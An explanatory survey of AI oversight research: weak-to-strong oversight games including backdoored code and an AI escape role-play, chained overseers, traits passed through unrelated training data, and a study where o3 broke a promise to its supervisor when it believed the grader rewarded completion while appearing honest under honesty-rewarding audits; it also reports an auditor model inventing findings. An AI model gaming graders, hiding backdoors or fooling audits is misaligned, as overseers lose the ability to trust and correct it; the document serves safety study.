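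Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that monitors that catch reward hacking early in training may miss it later. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. This can also prevent cheating that the monitor missed. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

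### Oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. One model, the Guard, tries to catch or control another, called Houdini. The researchers gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)),

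so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. They assumed that a model's skill at a game stays flat until it has enough general ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once it plays as well as possible. Models that wrote programs for a simple counting game followed roughly this pattern.

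| Game | Houdini's task | Guard's task | Estimated success across a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Survive as the one secret Mafia member among six players | Five villagers try to identify the Mafia member and vote them out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Judge which answer is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Add a hidden flaw to a program that still passes its tests | Recognise that the code is suspicious | 10.0% |
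| Wargames | Play an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Play the monitor trying to stop it | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half of the time. More encouragingly, judges improved as their general ability increased, while debaters became no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, Houdini gained more from general ability than the Guard did. More capable models were no better at hiding their backdoors, but more of the backdoors they wrote worked.

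The games only roughly resemble real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. An AI that acts out an escape in a story may be unable to escape in reality.

### A chain of overseers

Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen in a chain where each Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the next Guard. Every link has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each link. Their estimates for the four games use the number of links that makes overall success most likely.

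Suppose the target model is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability. Skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and a Guard has an 800-point lead in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability.

| Links | Chance that each link succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 83% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 88% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 78% |

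Shorter steps help at first because each Guard faces an easier opponent. But a Guard loses about 1% of the time to a model of equal ability, so extra steps eventually add more risk than they remove. If equally capable models each won half the time, a single step would be best. Across a 400-point gap, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. The induction argument, which relies on small increases in capability, therefore requires tasks that give the overseer a strong advantage over an equally capable model.

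A long chain needs very reliable links.

| Chance that the whole chain should succeed | Needed per link, 10 links | Needed per link, 100 links |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 98.95% | 99.89% |
| 99% | 99.90% | 99.99% |

In the Elo formula, a success rate of 99.9% corresponds to a lead of about 1,200 points, and 99.99% to about 1,600. At the 400-point gap, the success rates in all four games were well below 99.9%.

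The risk also grows if developers repeat the process. If every complete chain has a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance that people are still in control falls to about half after 69 chains. That takes 69 years at one chain a year, but less than six at one a month.

These calculations treat the links as independent. But one undetected error could corrupt every later Guard, or a mistake at one link could make the next one easier to catch. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and did not train a chain of models.

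### Traits that nobody labelled

A new model can inherit traits from the model that wrote its training data, even when the data seems unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. A tendency to give harmful answers also passed through lists of numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with obviously bad associations.

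The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. Models with a common base start with nearly the same parameters, so training one to write numbers more like the other's also tends to make the rest of its behaviour more similar. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a small training step. Distillation often trains a model on the outputs of a closely related model. Checking the content of every example would not reveal a trait passed on this way.

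Reinforcement learning can also spread a trait that the judge doesn't directly reward. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five good and five bad. Four of the good ones sound confident, but only one of the bad ones does. If training makes the good answers twice as likely relative to the bad ones, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this effect with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. In a simulation with a few possible actions, all fixed in advance, an unrewarded trait became more common when it correlated positively with reward and less common when it correlated negatively. The trait couldn't spread if no action showed it. The equation closely matched the simulated changes, but the simulation is much simpler than a language model's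 training.

### Learning to side with the grader

An automated grader scores a model's outputs during training, and the model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found a way to tell these two kinds of model apart (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

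Their method changes what the model believes about its grader:

1. They write thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer one way of writing a list in code and users another.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
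3. They give both copies ordinary tasks and compare how often each does what its grader supposedly wants.

Stating the graders' preferences in a prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise that it is being tested. Reversing the preferences also matters, because a model told only that graders like a certain style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

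Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it could not complete the task without the tool.

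| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise almost every time when it believed that honesty earned the reward, so an audit that rewarded honesty would have made it look trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. However, the trend in o3 was stronger on some tests than on others, and all the o3 versions came from a single training run.

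The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in training and abilities, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the effect.

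Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

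Suppose developers have 10,000 training attempts to divide among environments that each call for a different skill. The model practises each skill 1,000 times if there are 10 environments, but only 10 times if there are 1,000. In either case, it can practise "find out what the grader checks" in all 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Developers therefore face a dilemma, because they also use varied training to stop models from relying on narrow tricks. Neither work shows that variety caused the trend in o3.

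Training can also spread good traits. OpenAI mixed a small share of examples that reward beneficial traits into ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model's behaviour improved in situations beyond those examples. A model that had learned what alignment graders reward might show some of the same improvement, so it would be useful to repeat Højmark and colleagues' test on this model.

### Keeping errors from building up

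Developers can have people check a fresh sample of outputs in every round and correct the errors they find. Suppose each round adds two percentage points of error, and people then remove half of all the errors present. The error rate levels off at about two points. Without checks, it would reach 20 points after ten rounds. But if people can't recognise a quarter of the new errors, those alone add up to five points after ten rounds.

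Developers also have to check many answers. To be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. People would need AI help to judge the harder answers, and the AI might make the same errors that the check is meant to find.

There is some evidence that fresh judgements help. In the Atari experiment described earlier, an AI player's real score collapsed once researchers stopped updating its reward model, but people could easily judge that game. OpenAI's labellers kept judging new book summaries during training, and the last model was still worse than the one before it.

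Another safeguard is the held-out audit, a test whose results developers never use in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study by Højmark and colleagues, recommends auditing models during training as well as afterwards. If developers find misbehaviour and simply penalise it, the model may learn only what graders reward in that situation. Repeatedly adjusting the training until a model passes an audit would also make the audit part of the training signal.

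Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, note that current AI auditing systems mostly fail against models trained to hide their behaviour. They trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate models with hidden instructions, but their first two reward schemes led it to invent alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established.

They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training cases had no hidden behaviour. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. It also did well on harder models that had learned their hidden behaviour in training. This is direct evidence that audits can improve, but Rosu and Wang knew what they had hidden. Nobody will have a known answer to check against when a trait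 arises by accident over several rounds.

Small capability steps are the least tested of the three. The calculations by Engels and colleagues support them only where the overseer has a large advantage over an equally capable model, and assume that each model becomes a trustworthy Guard once the previous model has succeeded in that role. Small steps may also increase the risk of hidden inheritance, since a model and its slightly improved successor are likely to share a base. Developers could generate the training data with a model that has a different base, which stopped the owl preference from being passed on in the experiments by Cloud and colleagues. However, a common misconception that both bases had learned from human writing would still pass to the next model.
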